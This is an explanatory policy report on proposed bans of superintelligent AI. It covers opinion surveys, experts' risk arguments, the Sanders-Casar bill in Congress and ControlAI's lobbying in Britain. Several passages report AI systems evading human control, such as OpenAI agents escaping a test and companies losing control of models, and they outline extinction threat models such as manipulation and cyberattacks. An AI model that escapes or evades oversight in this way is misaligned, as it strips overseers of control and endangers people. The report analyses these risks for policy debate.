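The ban in this survey differs from a ban on superintelligence in what it would prohibit and why. An AI that feels pain might be no smarter than a dog, and a superintelligent AI might feel nothing. People may want to ban AI with feelings to prevent it from suffering or to avoid arguments about its rights, whereas supporters of a ban on superintelligence mainly want to protect humans. These motives overlap somewhat, since 59% of the public and 46% of researchers thought that AI with feelings would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without them. But a researcher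 could consistently oppose one ban and support the other.

Most researchers who opposed the ban still saw a role for government. In the same survey, 78% of researchers rejected the idea that governments should never regulate AI with subjective experience, compared with 70% of the public. The two groups differed more on how soon to act. Two-thirds of the public wanted regulation immediately, while researchers were split, with 41% in favour and 40% against.

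Majorities of both groups, 85% of the public and 68% of researchers, also wanted developers to start putting safeguards in place. The gap was wide on a ban and on immediate regulation, but narrower on safeguards. If the same holds for superintelligence, many researchers would accept safety rules but reject a ban, though this is only a guess from a survey about a different technology.

The public's answers to this question also vary between surveys. Dreksler and colleagues point out that almost 70% of respondents supported banning sentient AI in the Sentience Institute's survey a year earlier. In their own survey, only 31% supported a government ban on something very similar. They gave respondents a definition and let them answer "I don't know" or neither agree nor disagree. The two surveys also had different samples and surrounding questions, so it isn't clear which change mattered most.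 The difference of almost 40 points is larger than the gap between the public and researchers.

### The experts' arguments

Geoffrey Hinton argues for caution because humans have never lived alongside anything more intelligent than themselves, and companies are building such AI before anyone knows whether humans can. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable guess at the risk of human extinction from AI over the next ten years, though he admitted that nobody knows how to calculate it. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he listed several ways extinction could happen, including manipulation through conversation, engineered viruses and cyberattacks.

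*The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a 2025 paper, lists Hinton's estimate of the danger as 50%. His newer estimate is lower but covers only the next ten years, so it doesn't necessarily mean he has become less worried.

Yoshua Bengio worries most about AI systems that act in the world instead of only answering questions. He told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that systems able to evade human control were "on the horizon", and he has said that governments may not have decades to respond to AI, as they did with climate change. Both men signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a conditional ban. Their arguments support a conditional ban better than a permanent one, because the danger they describe comes from not knowing how to control AI and would shrink if researchers learned how.

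Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is far more certain. He argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. Developers train these systems without designing their inner workings, so engineers can't inspect them to learn what they will try to do, and goals that held during training may not last once a system can rewrite itself. In 2023 he wrote that governments should be willing to enforce international limits on computing power by destroying data centres in air strikes. People who share his fears may still consider a ban enforced this way too dangerous.

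Other insiders want to slow AI development without a ban. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in favour of pacing development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, followed on 12 September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and international cooperation. Insider.gr, citing *Bloomberg*, reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told his staff he was also open to slowing down.

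Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%, counting both misbehaving AI and people who misuse it. Someone with that view can still think the likely benefits justify going ahead carefully. Pacing also suits a company that already has a leading model, because it keeps the company in business and could hold back rivals trying to catch up. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason not to treat him as a neutral expert.

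Irving considers Amodei's proposal too weak. He argues that companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, since any of them could stop on its own. The usual reply is that the others would carry on, perhaps with less concern for safety. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more, says he would leave if he didn't believe his work there directly reduced that risk. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who helped invent a technique behind ChatGPT, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. All of them accept that the danger is real, but they disagree about whether a careful developer reduces it by taking part.

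Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has argued for years that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can't lead to human-level intelligence because they don't properly understand the physical world and can't plan well. He expects engineers to make more capable systems safe gradually, as they did with jet engines, and has warned that restricting research would entrench the largest companies.

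If LeCun is right that current methods won't lead to human-level AI, a ban limited to superintelligence would stop very little of today's work and so do little harm. His objection is stronger against the American and British bills, whose restrictions on precursors could affect existing research. It would be much weaker if companies reached human-level AI with current methods.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also doubts that language models are close to general intelligence, but he supports regulating AI. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, and in May he told the US Senate that new AI systems should go through a safety review like the one for medicines. He thinks unreliable AI can do serious damage without being superintelligent.

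The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more directly to prohibition. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, which gives institutions time to adapt. They think limiting who can build advanced AI would concentrate power in a few hands, and that governments should make society better able to withstand accidents and misuse. Their case depends on that slow pace, and a supporter of a ban who expects AI to start improving itself within a few years would say that institutions won't have decades to adapt.

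### Why signatures can't be counted as votes

Campaigners often cite the number of eminent people who have signed a letter as evidence of what experts think, but letters have no response rate because nobody records how many people read them and declined to sign. The 1,100 people who signed the employees' letter of July 2026 were a majority of those it reached if it reached 2,000 people, but about one in 18 if it reached 20,000.

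People who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter or feared for their jobs. Those who did sign agreed that the risk deserved attention, but may have had different policies in mind. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies, for example, all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but the companies went on developing more powerful models while Hinton and Bengio came to support a prohibition.

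Letters also attract people who already care about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how strong this effect can be. Before a Harvard event about AI risk, audience members estimated the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, answering a question adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their average was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' average of 16.2%. Slightly different wording and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but the paper also attributes it to who chose to attend.

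## How has the US Congress responded to proposals for a ban?

Congress has not voted on a ban on superintelligence. A small group of progressives has proposed one. Other members who worry about AI have mostly proposed testing, incident reports, voluntary guidelines or powers to shut down dangerous systems. The Democrats' victory in November 2026 made a hearing on the ban more likely, but President Trump opposes any slowdown and can veto bills until January 2029.

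### What the bill would do

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

The permanent ban would make it illegal to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute superintelligence, and would also cover some less capable systems with dangerous abilities. The separate pause would affect companies much sooner. In the House bill, it covers any system trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, regardless of what the system can do. That many operations would take about 12 days on 10,000 chips that each perform a million billion operations a second.

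During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune the systems it covers, or deploy any they hadn't yet released. People could presumably keep using models that were already public. But developers also use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, to correct faults, so the pause could stop a company from making an existing model safer unless the law allowed an exception.

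The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. This would give the president a lot of control over how long it lasted. A president who disliked the department could leave its posts empty, but that would prolong the pause, so AI companies would have a strong reason to want the department staffed and working.

After the pause, companies would need the department's permission to develop the most advanced systems. Roll Call reports that they would have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing anything to the public. According to Tom's Guide, the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it. The head of the department would adjust the computing threshold every year. A fixed threshold would become less useful as developers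 find ways to get the same performance from less computing power.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from working in the industry. The sponsors compare the prison term to the existing penalty for unlawfully building nuclear weapons. A company could lose its assets and intellectual property, or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which, according to MeriTalk, would force it to dissolve permanently.

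The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. The new department would work on these with the State Department, and the government could use export controls to hold back development abroad.

The Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Republicans controlled both committees, and neither bill had left committee by November.

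### Who supports it

The Standard names Sanders, Casar and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, among the members of Congress who introduced the bill. None of the three is a Republican, although most Republican likely voters supported the proposal in the Data for Progress poll.

However, cosponsoring a bill is a much bigger commitment than supporting it in a poll. Voters risked nothing by telling a pollster they supported this one, but a Republican who cosponsored it would be publicly opposing Trump six weeks before an election, on an issue that few voters ranked first.

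Milder AI bills have also struggled to attract cosponsors. Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require testing rather than impose a ban, has been bipartisan from the start. Yet Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists cosponsors from only two states, Connecticut and Tennessee, so at most four senators had joined Hawley. Only one of them sat on the 28-member Commerce Committee. A short list of cosponsors is therefore weak evidence that members object to a ban in particular.

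Sanders has used polls to argue that the public is on his side. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, an article for the Wall Street Journal, he cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good and 74% thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate it. Those figures support his claim that people are worried and want regulation, but they don't show that people want to ban superintelligence.

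Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said a ban would be a good thing "for the foreseeable future". Both remarks fit a conditional ban at least as well as a permanent one.

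#### Sanders and Bannon

The idea has attracted some support on the right outside Congress. On 15 September Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation. This is evidently the AI conference that ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports he attended that week alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon. Sanders also invited fellow members of Congress to a briefing with experts.

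Sanders and Bannon had already united against data centres, according to Axios, and Bannon had signed the Statement on Superintelligence in 2025. But the Statement calls for a conditional ban, and Bannon can share a platform with Sanders without endorsing his bill. Conservatives may also find a new cabinet department that can license an industry harder to accept than a one-sentence prohibition. Bannon holds no office, so his support would help the bill only if it persuaded Republicans in office.

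### Objections and replies

#### China

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a technology policy think tank, opposed the bill on the day of the announcement. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that China would not stop developing advanced AI just because the United States did, so a ban would make America lose its lead without removing the danger.

Casar responded, in remarks transcribed by Grabien, that the United States should seek international agreements, as it did during the Cold War. A weakness of this comparison is that the Sanders-Casar bill would stop American companies immediately, whether or not China agreed to anything. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons while both kept large arsenals, so neither had to disarm first.

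In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quoted industry leaders who say they would be willing to slow down if others did too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. A pause in the United States alone would not meet either man's condition.

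Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry opposed a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to set its own safety rules based on how much risk it will tolerate. That is a good argument against leaving safety to the companies, but it doesn't answer the point about China.

A better reply is that the United States would gain little by building superintelligence before China if nobody could control it. Castro's argument is strongest if superintelligence can be controlled, or if the pause gives China an advantage in ordinary AI long before anyone builds superintelligence. The bill's export controls are meant to slow development abroad but might not slow it enough.

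Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, proposed an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards, a more modest measure than a ban.

#### Lost benefits

ITIF also argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, and that many of the worst dangers remain speculative. Tom's Hardware reports that a man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked Ansari to reconsider her November call for a ban, saying AI research might save his life.

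Casar said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Because the bill would not pause all AI systems, specialised medical software trained with less computing power could presumably continue, but the most advanced general models, which scientists also use, could not. This loss would come mainly from the pause. A ban on superintelligence alone would take away benefits that nobody has yet, though they could be very large if superintelligence turned out to be safe.

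Sanders rejected the charge that he was exaggerating the danger, saying he would "rather be called an alarmist" than be a grandfather "asleep at the wheel", Common Dreams reports. His office pointed to the recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. These are good evidence that companies can temporarily lose control of existing models, but much weaker evidence that a more capable system would destroy humanity, a claim that ITIF calls speculative.

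#### Existing systems

Reason objected that the bill's list of banned abilities would criminalise today's AI. Tom's Guide said the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot but could delay the next generation.

The recklessness requirement may protect some developers from prison. In criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know about a serious risk and ignore it. A developer would have a defence if its model turned out to be able to deceive people and there had been no earlier sign of this. But companies now test their models for such abilities and publish the results, so many could hardly claim not to know. The system could still be illegal even if nobody went to prison.

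#### Enforcement

A government can find large data centres fairly easily, but it can't tell from outside what a company is training in them. The bill therefore relies on companies to submit plans in advance and on officials to monitor systems throughout development. Checking a model just before release would be too late if the danger arose earlier, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test.

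The ban would also need a president willing to enforce it, because the department would belong to the executive branch. Trump has said that his government will encourage superintelligence, so even if Congress passed the ban, the department might do little to enforce it until a new president took office.

Even some campaigners against the dangers of superintelligence have doubts about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking the problem seriously, but that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

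### What other members have proposed

By mid-September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Several came in response to the incidents that Sanders and Casar cited. A bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, Casar and dozens of other lawmakers demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and he later said the companies had failed to answer most of his questions.

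On the day that Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reports that it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Both bills responded to the same events, but the one with a Republican sponsor would impose no requirements on companies.

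That month, ten House members from both parties also urged their leaders to move faster on AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. So there was some bipartisan agreement that Congress should act, but not that it should pass a ban.

Members of Congress differ on how to handle AI that develops new AI in place of humans. Casar wants to halt work on it. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to make companies disclose such work and submit to audits, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would also require more reporting of safety incidents and would leave stricter state laws in force. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the original bill with her, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without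 him. It may therefore be difficult to win Republican support even for disclosure and audits.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Compulsory for companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 (Legisletter) | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Federal testing of advanced systems | Yes, with fines of at least $1 million a day |
| "Kill switch" bill, July 2026 (Baeza Garcia) | House members | Let the government shut down or restrict risky models | Yes, if the government uses the power |
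| Stop Rogue AI Act, September 2026 (Common Dreams) | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Federal guidelines for using AI agents | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 (The Standard) | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Permanent ban, pause and federal approval of advanced systems | Yes, with prison terms |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version, November 2026 (Lau and colleagues) | Trahan (Democrat) | Incident reports, plus disclosure and audits of AI that builds AI | Yes |

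Most of these proposals resemble the safety standards that likely voters preferred to a ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll. By that measure, members who favour testing and audits are closer to the public than Sanders is. But the same voters also preferred a ban to no regulation, and Congress had not passed any of the bills in the table.

### The Trump administration

Trump rejected a slowdown in his speech to the United Nations on 22 September, the day before Sanders introduced his bill. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said of superintelligence. He presented AI as a race with China and attacked what he called a "globalist scheme to control" it. Casar answered that Trump wanted to encourage a technology that experts were warning could cause countless deaths. But Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so his speech doesn't show that he had considered the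 technology the bill would ban.

Trump's existing policy conflicts with the bill more directly. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing before companies release new models, though the order includes some national security measures. In June Trump also created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Sanders and Casar's bill would legally require federal approval.

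On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary, and a company that broke its promises would face no legal penalty, but it gives Republicans in Congress a reason to say that someone is dealing with the problem.

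AI company leaders Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all called for greater government oversight, which put them at odds with Trump, ABC News reports. None of them was asking for the Sanders-Casar bill. OpenAI and Anthropic supported giving the government some way to slow the industry down, which doesn't imply support for a permanent ban.

### Money and pressure on Congress

Sanders blames a "corrupt campaign finance system" for Congress's failure to act. Common Dreams reports that large AI companies put tens of millions of dollars into the midterm elections. That is enough to worry a candidate in a close race, but it doesn't show that any member opposed a ban because of the money. Nor does the total show what the companies wanted in return, since it could include money from companies that favor federal rules as well as from those that want none. Republican leaders also had other reasons to oppose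 the bill, including Trump's position and their general dislike of regulation.

The industry began to adjust after the Democrats won. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI, looked for Democratic lobbyists before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress in December. The hearings were about chip sales to China and Huang's conduct, not superintelligence.

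Advocacy groups also lobbied Congress, mostly for measures short of a ban. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked Congress to require reports of AI incidents and to let the government stop companies from deploying catastrophically risky models. Resistbot's petition *No More Blank Checks for AI* did ask members to cosponsor the ban, but it had only 86 signatures after its launch on 26 October. One small petition is weak evidence of national opinion, but it gave members no reason to fear losing votes.

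In April, Punchbowl News surveyed senior congressional aides, and few expected AI to be a top issue for voters. Punchbowl didn't ask about a ban, and aides may answer differently now, after the incidents in July and the ballot measures in November.

### After the election

The day after the Democrats won both chambers, Ansari wrote on X that the party's agenda "on day 1" should include a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence. The House bill is before the House Oversight Committee, where she sits on two subcommittees but doesn't lead either.

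The party's leaders had not taken up her demand by 1 December. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, had declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee chairs then lobbied against the idea because it would take power from their own committees. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint House-Senate committee on AI. Schumer hadn't said whether he supported it. The leaders had debated who in Congress should handle AI, but not yet whether to ban any of it.

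Other members organised around a more moderate aim. George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen House members have joined. They want to reduce the dangers of AI without giving up America's lead, and they plan to help write bills and respond quickly to incidents. A pause that applied only to American companies would be hard to reconcile with keeping that lead.

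The two parties came closer to agreement on restricting China's AI. Jeffries and the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, both supported using the annual defence bill to limit chip exports. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Members who might never vote to stop American companies can support export limits because they slow a rival, and the limits raise none of ITIF's objections about losing the race.

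Democrats thinking of running for president have also favoured regulation so far. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives want the party's 2028 candidates to prioritise the ban. Sanders said candidates had to start talking about it now. But Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, announced a plan to regulate AI, and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered his state to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies.

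The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will expire, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs. In the next Congress, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They could hold hearings and pass a ban in the House without any Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. If Trump vetoed the ban, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.

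## How have parliamentarians in Britain and elsewhere responded, and what did lobbying achieve?

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI collected 125 legislators' signatures on a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers went further and asked the prime minister to support a ban on superintelligence. By early December the government had introduced neither the rules nor the ban, although Prime Minister Andy Burnham had promised to seek an international agreement on keeping AI under human control.

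### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started asking legislators for meetings. It dates its first briefings to November 2024, while an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum puts the start in December. About three policy advisers cold-contacted parliamentarians and met those who agreed. They explained why superintelligent AI might cause human extinction and asked the parliamentarians to sign a public statement. They then encouraged signatories to speak out and to act in Parliament.

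By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, ControlAI had collected 125 signatures. Of these, 93 came from Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 MPs had signed, or 7% of the Commons. The other 32 came from members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which have no vote on Westminster bills.

The list published with ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* crosses party lines. It includes John McDonnell of the Labour left, the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, two bishops, and Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

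Nearly half (48.5%) of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. If that rate applied to all 160 meetings, the meetings would have produced about 78 of the signatures, and the rest would have come from people who signed without a briefing or already agreed. ControlAI also gave the public tools for writing to politicians. Its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to those emails.

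The 48.5% doesn't show how many parliamentarians would sign if ControlAI briefed all of them, because those who accept a meeting about human extinction with an unfamiliar organisation are probably more curious or worried than colleagues who ignore the email. ControlAI could have measured the effect of its briefings by inviting a random half of its list first, then comparing the two halves. Still, it collected these signatures before the Hugging Face break-in became public in July, so that incident can't explain them.

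### What the signatories agreed to

The statement says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", but it asks the government only to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", not to ban superintelligence. Labour made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto. Labour MPs could therefore sign without opposing party policy, and Conservatives could sign to point out that Labour hadn't delivered it.

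Binding regulation could mean compulsory safety tests, incident reports or a licence to train large models. The statement also praises specialised AI for its benefits to science, medicine and public services. Someone who wants strict rules for AI companies but opposes a ban could sign it, as could someone who wants superintelligence banned permanently. The 125 signatures are good evidence that the signatories support regulation, but they can't show how many wanted a ban.

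### Was the campaign unusually successful?

lgonza and the co-author conclude that ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent British political history, and recommend giving it more money. They are not independent. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI commented on their draft and supplied much of their data. They disclosed all this and invited criticism.

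The evaluation compared ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns, chosen for their variety. Three are similar enough to ControlAI's for a rough comparison of how quickly each won over legislators. Zero Hour wants a new climate and nature law, the People's Pledge wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask wanted a law to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The yearly rates in the table are calculated from the evaluation's totals.

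| Campaign (lgonza) | Legislators who signed | Time taken | All legislators per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125, including about 46 MPs | 16 months | 94 | 35 |
| Zero Hour | 246, including 192 MPs | About 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

ControlAI appears to have recruited supporters quickly when the count includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Among MPs alone, it recruited no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. Zero Hour's average covers more than five years, and Zero Hour may have recruited faster at the start, when it could approach its most likely supporters.

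The claim about resources has better support. ControlAI gained about 31 legislators a year for each member of its parliamentary staff, compared with 6 to 12 for the Big Ask, which had 10 to 20 such staff. But Zero Hour had only one or two and gained 22 to 45 a year per staff member, so ControlAI was not clearly more efficient. Zero Hour also had more than 75,000 registered supporters who could put pressure on their MPs.

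The campaigns asked for different commitments too. MPs supported the Big Ask by signing an early day motion, which formally registers an opinion at little risk to them. ControlAI asked them to publicly endorse a claim about human extinction, which could have made them look foolish. When it started, according to the evaluation, only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. The other campaigns began with causes that most politicians already knew.

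However, the issue's unfamiliarity may have made it easier for MPs to sign. The parties had no settled position on superintelligence, so few MPs would have had to defy their leaders, and no organised group was asking them not to sign.

The Big Ask's climate bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after the campaign's launch and became law two years later. By contrast, about two years after ControlAI's first briefings, the government had not introduced a bill of the kind ControlAI's statement requests.

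#### Ministers heard mostly from companies

ControlAI focused mostly on backbenchers, members who hold no government post, while AI companies concentrated on ministers. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry or its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department then responsible for technology, companies had nearly nine meetings for every one held with any other kind of outside group.

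Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies, such as discussing investment and buying software, so the number of meetings doesn't prove that the industry shaped policy on superintelligence. But ministers decide which bills get time in Parliament, and a campaign can win over many backbenchers without reaching ministers.

### From briefings to a bill

Parliamentarians raised superintelligence in debates before anyone introduced a ban. On 8 January 2026, a member of the Lords urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and champion an international ban, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), a page on a website that republishes parliamentary records. The government replied by describing its testing of advanced models and up to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable (Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026)).

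In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. It would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as an AI threatening to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale. It would also have required ministers to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

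Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government later rejected this "kill switch", and argues that such a power could work only with international agreement. That is true of a model running abroad, but a British minister wouldn't need another country's permission to have a British data centre switched off.

Sobel then introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September, using the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. He told the Commons that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. He also said, referring to sovereignty, that Britain needed to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union (Pinsent Masons). Conservatives probably find a ban easier to support when superintelligence is presented as a threat to national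 security rather than as a failure of corporate regulation.

#### How the bill treats precursors

ControlAI's draft divides the precursors of superintelligence into three kinds and sets different rules for each. It would require monitoring of resources, starting with computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who uses their AI chips, how much they use and, where known, what for. They would also have to report any customer they suspected of breaking the law.

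The draft would restrict four AI skills: hacking, manipulating people into causing serious harm, obtaining money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. A skill would count only if the AI could use it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, for instance by filtering training data. The third kind of precursor, automated AI research, would be illegal.

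The rules on skills could affect ordinary products. An AI that gets better at writing software usually gets better at finding weaknesses in it, and the precautions would have to cover abilities that are likely to improve hacking indirectly. If a developer's work materially improved one of the four skills, a court would presume that the work carried a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer had failed to take proper account of that risk, and the precautions would have to be proportionate to it. Much would depend on how ministers wrote the regulations.

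The penalties are harsher than in the American Sanders-Casar bill. Individuals could go to prison for life, compared with a maximum of 20 years under that bill. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and courts would normally have to order the models involved to be destroyed. A company couldn't defend itself by arguing that it had meant to do good.

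But the ban would cover only projects that do a substantial part of their work in the United Kingdom, and most of the leading AI companies are American. Google DeepMind, based in London, could move research to California. The draft would therefore also require the government to seek a worldwide prohibition, though other countries could refuse to agree to one. The government would have to hold ministerial meetings on the subject at least twice a year and report annually to Parliament.

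### How many parliamentarians supported the ban?

Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham asking him to support it. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to pursue an international agreement.

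The fairest comparison for the letter is with the 93 Westminster members who had signed ControlAI's statement by May, not with all 125 signatories. On that basis, the ban had at least three-quarters as many named supporters as regulation. This is a surprisingly small drop for a much stronger demand, and ControlAI took 16 months to collect the statement's signatures.

Some of the letter's signatories may have been new, so it doesn't necessarily show that three-quarters of the earlier statement's supporters accepted a ban. But many had probably supported the statement too. Stan names five prominent signatories (Butler, McDonnell, Zac Goldsmith, Arlene Foster and the broadcaster Floella Benjamin), and all except Benjamin appear on ControlAI's list of the statement's supporters. The letter may have moved existing supporters towards a ban more than it brought in new ones, but five names are too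 few to be sure.

Those who signed the statement but not the letter didn't necessarily reject a ban, since some may have disliked other parts of Sobel's bill. The two groups together were a small minority. The letter's signatories made up about 5% of the two Houses, and nobody has published a comparable count of members who oppose a ban.

Campaigners sometimes cite the larger number of people who support the weaker demand when arguing for the stronger one. Before introducing his bill, Sobel wrote for PoliticsHome that he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians who recognised superintelligence as a security threat and supported binding regulation. He described the parliamentarians' statement accurately, but a reader could easily assume that all of them supported his bill.

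### What happened in the Commons?

The second reading of Sobel's bill, when MPs first debate a bill's principles, was due on Friday 13 November. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule usually come late in the day's list. If MPs run out of time before reaching one, a single objection stops it from going further that day. There appears to be no published report that MPs debated Sobel's bill.

The Commons scheduled a debate on advanced AI for 19 November. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes it as the first in the main chamber on regulating such systems. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, planned to call for binding rules and limits on "runaway machine intelligence". An earlier announcement gave the date as 26 October and used the term superintelligent AI rather than advanced AI (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to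 call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). Such debates let backbenchers press ministers but don't change the law.

Other parliamentarians wanted action without necessarily supporting Sobel's bill. The Labour MP Darren Jones wrote an open letter urging the United Nations to intervene against unsafe development of superintelligence. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for a new AI bill to deal with threats to human rights. Such a bill could include a ban, but it could also include rules on discrimination or surveillance.

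### Why did the government refuse?

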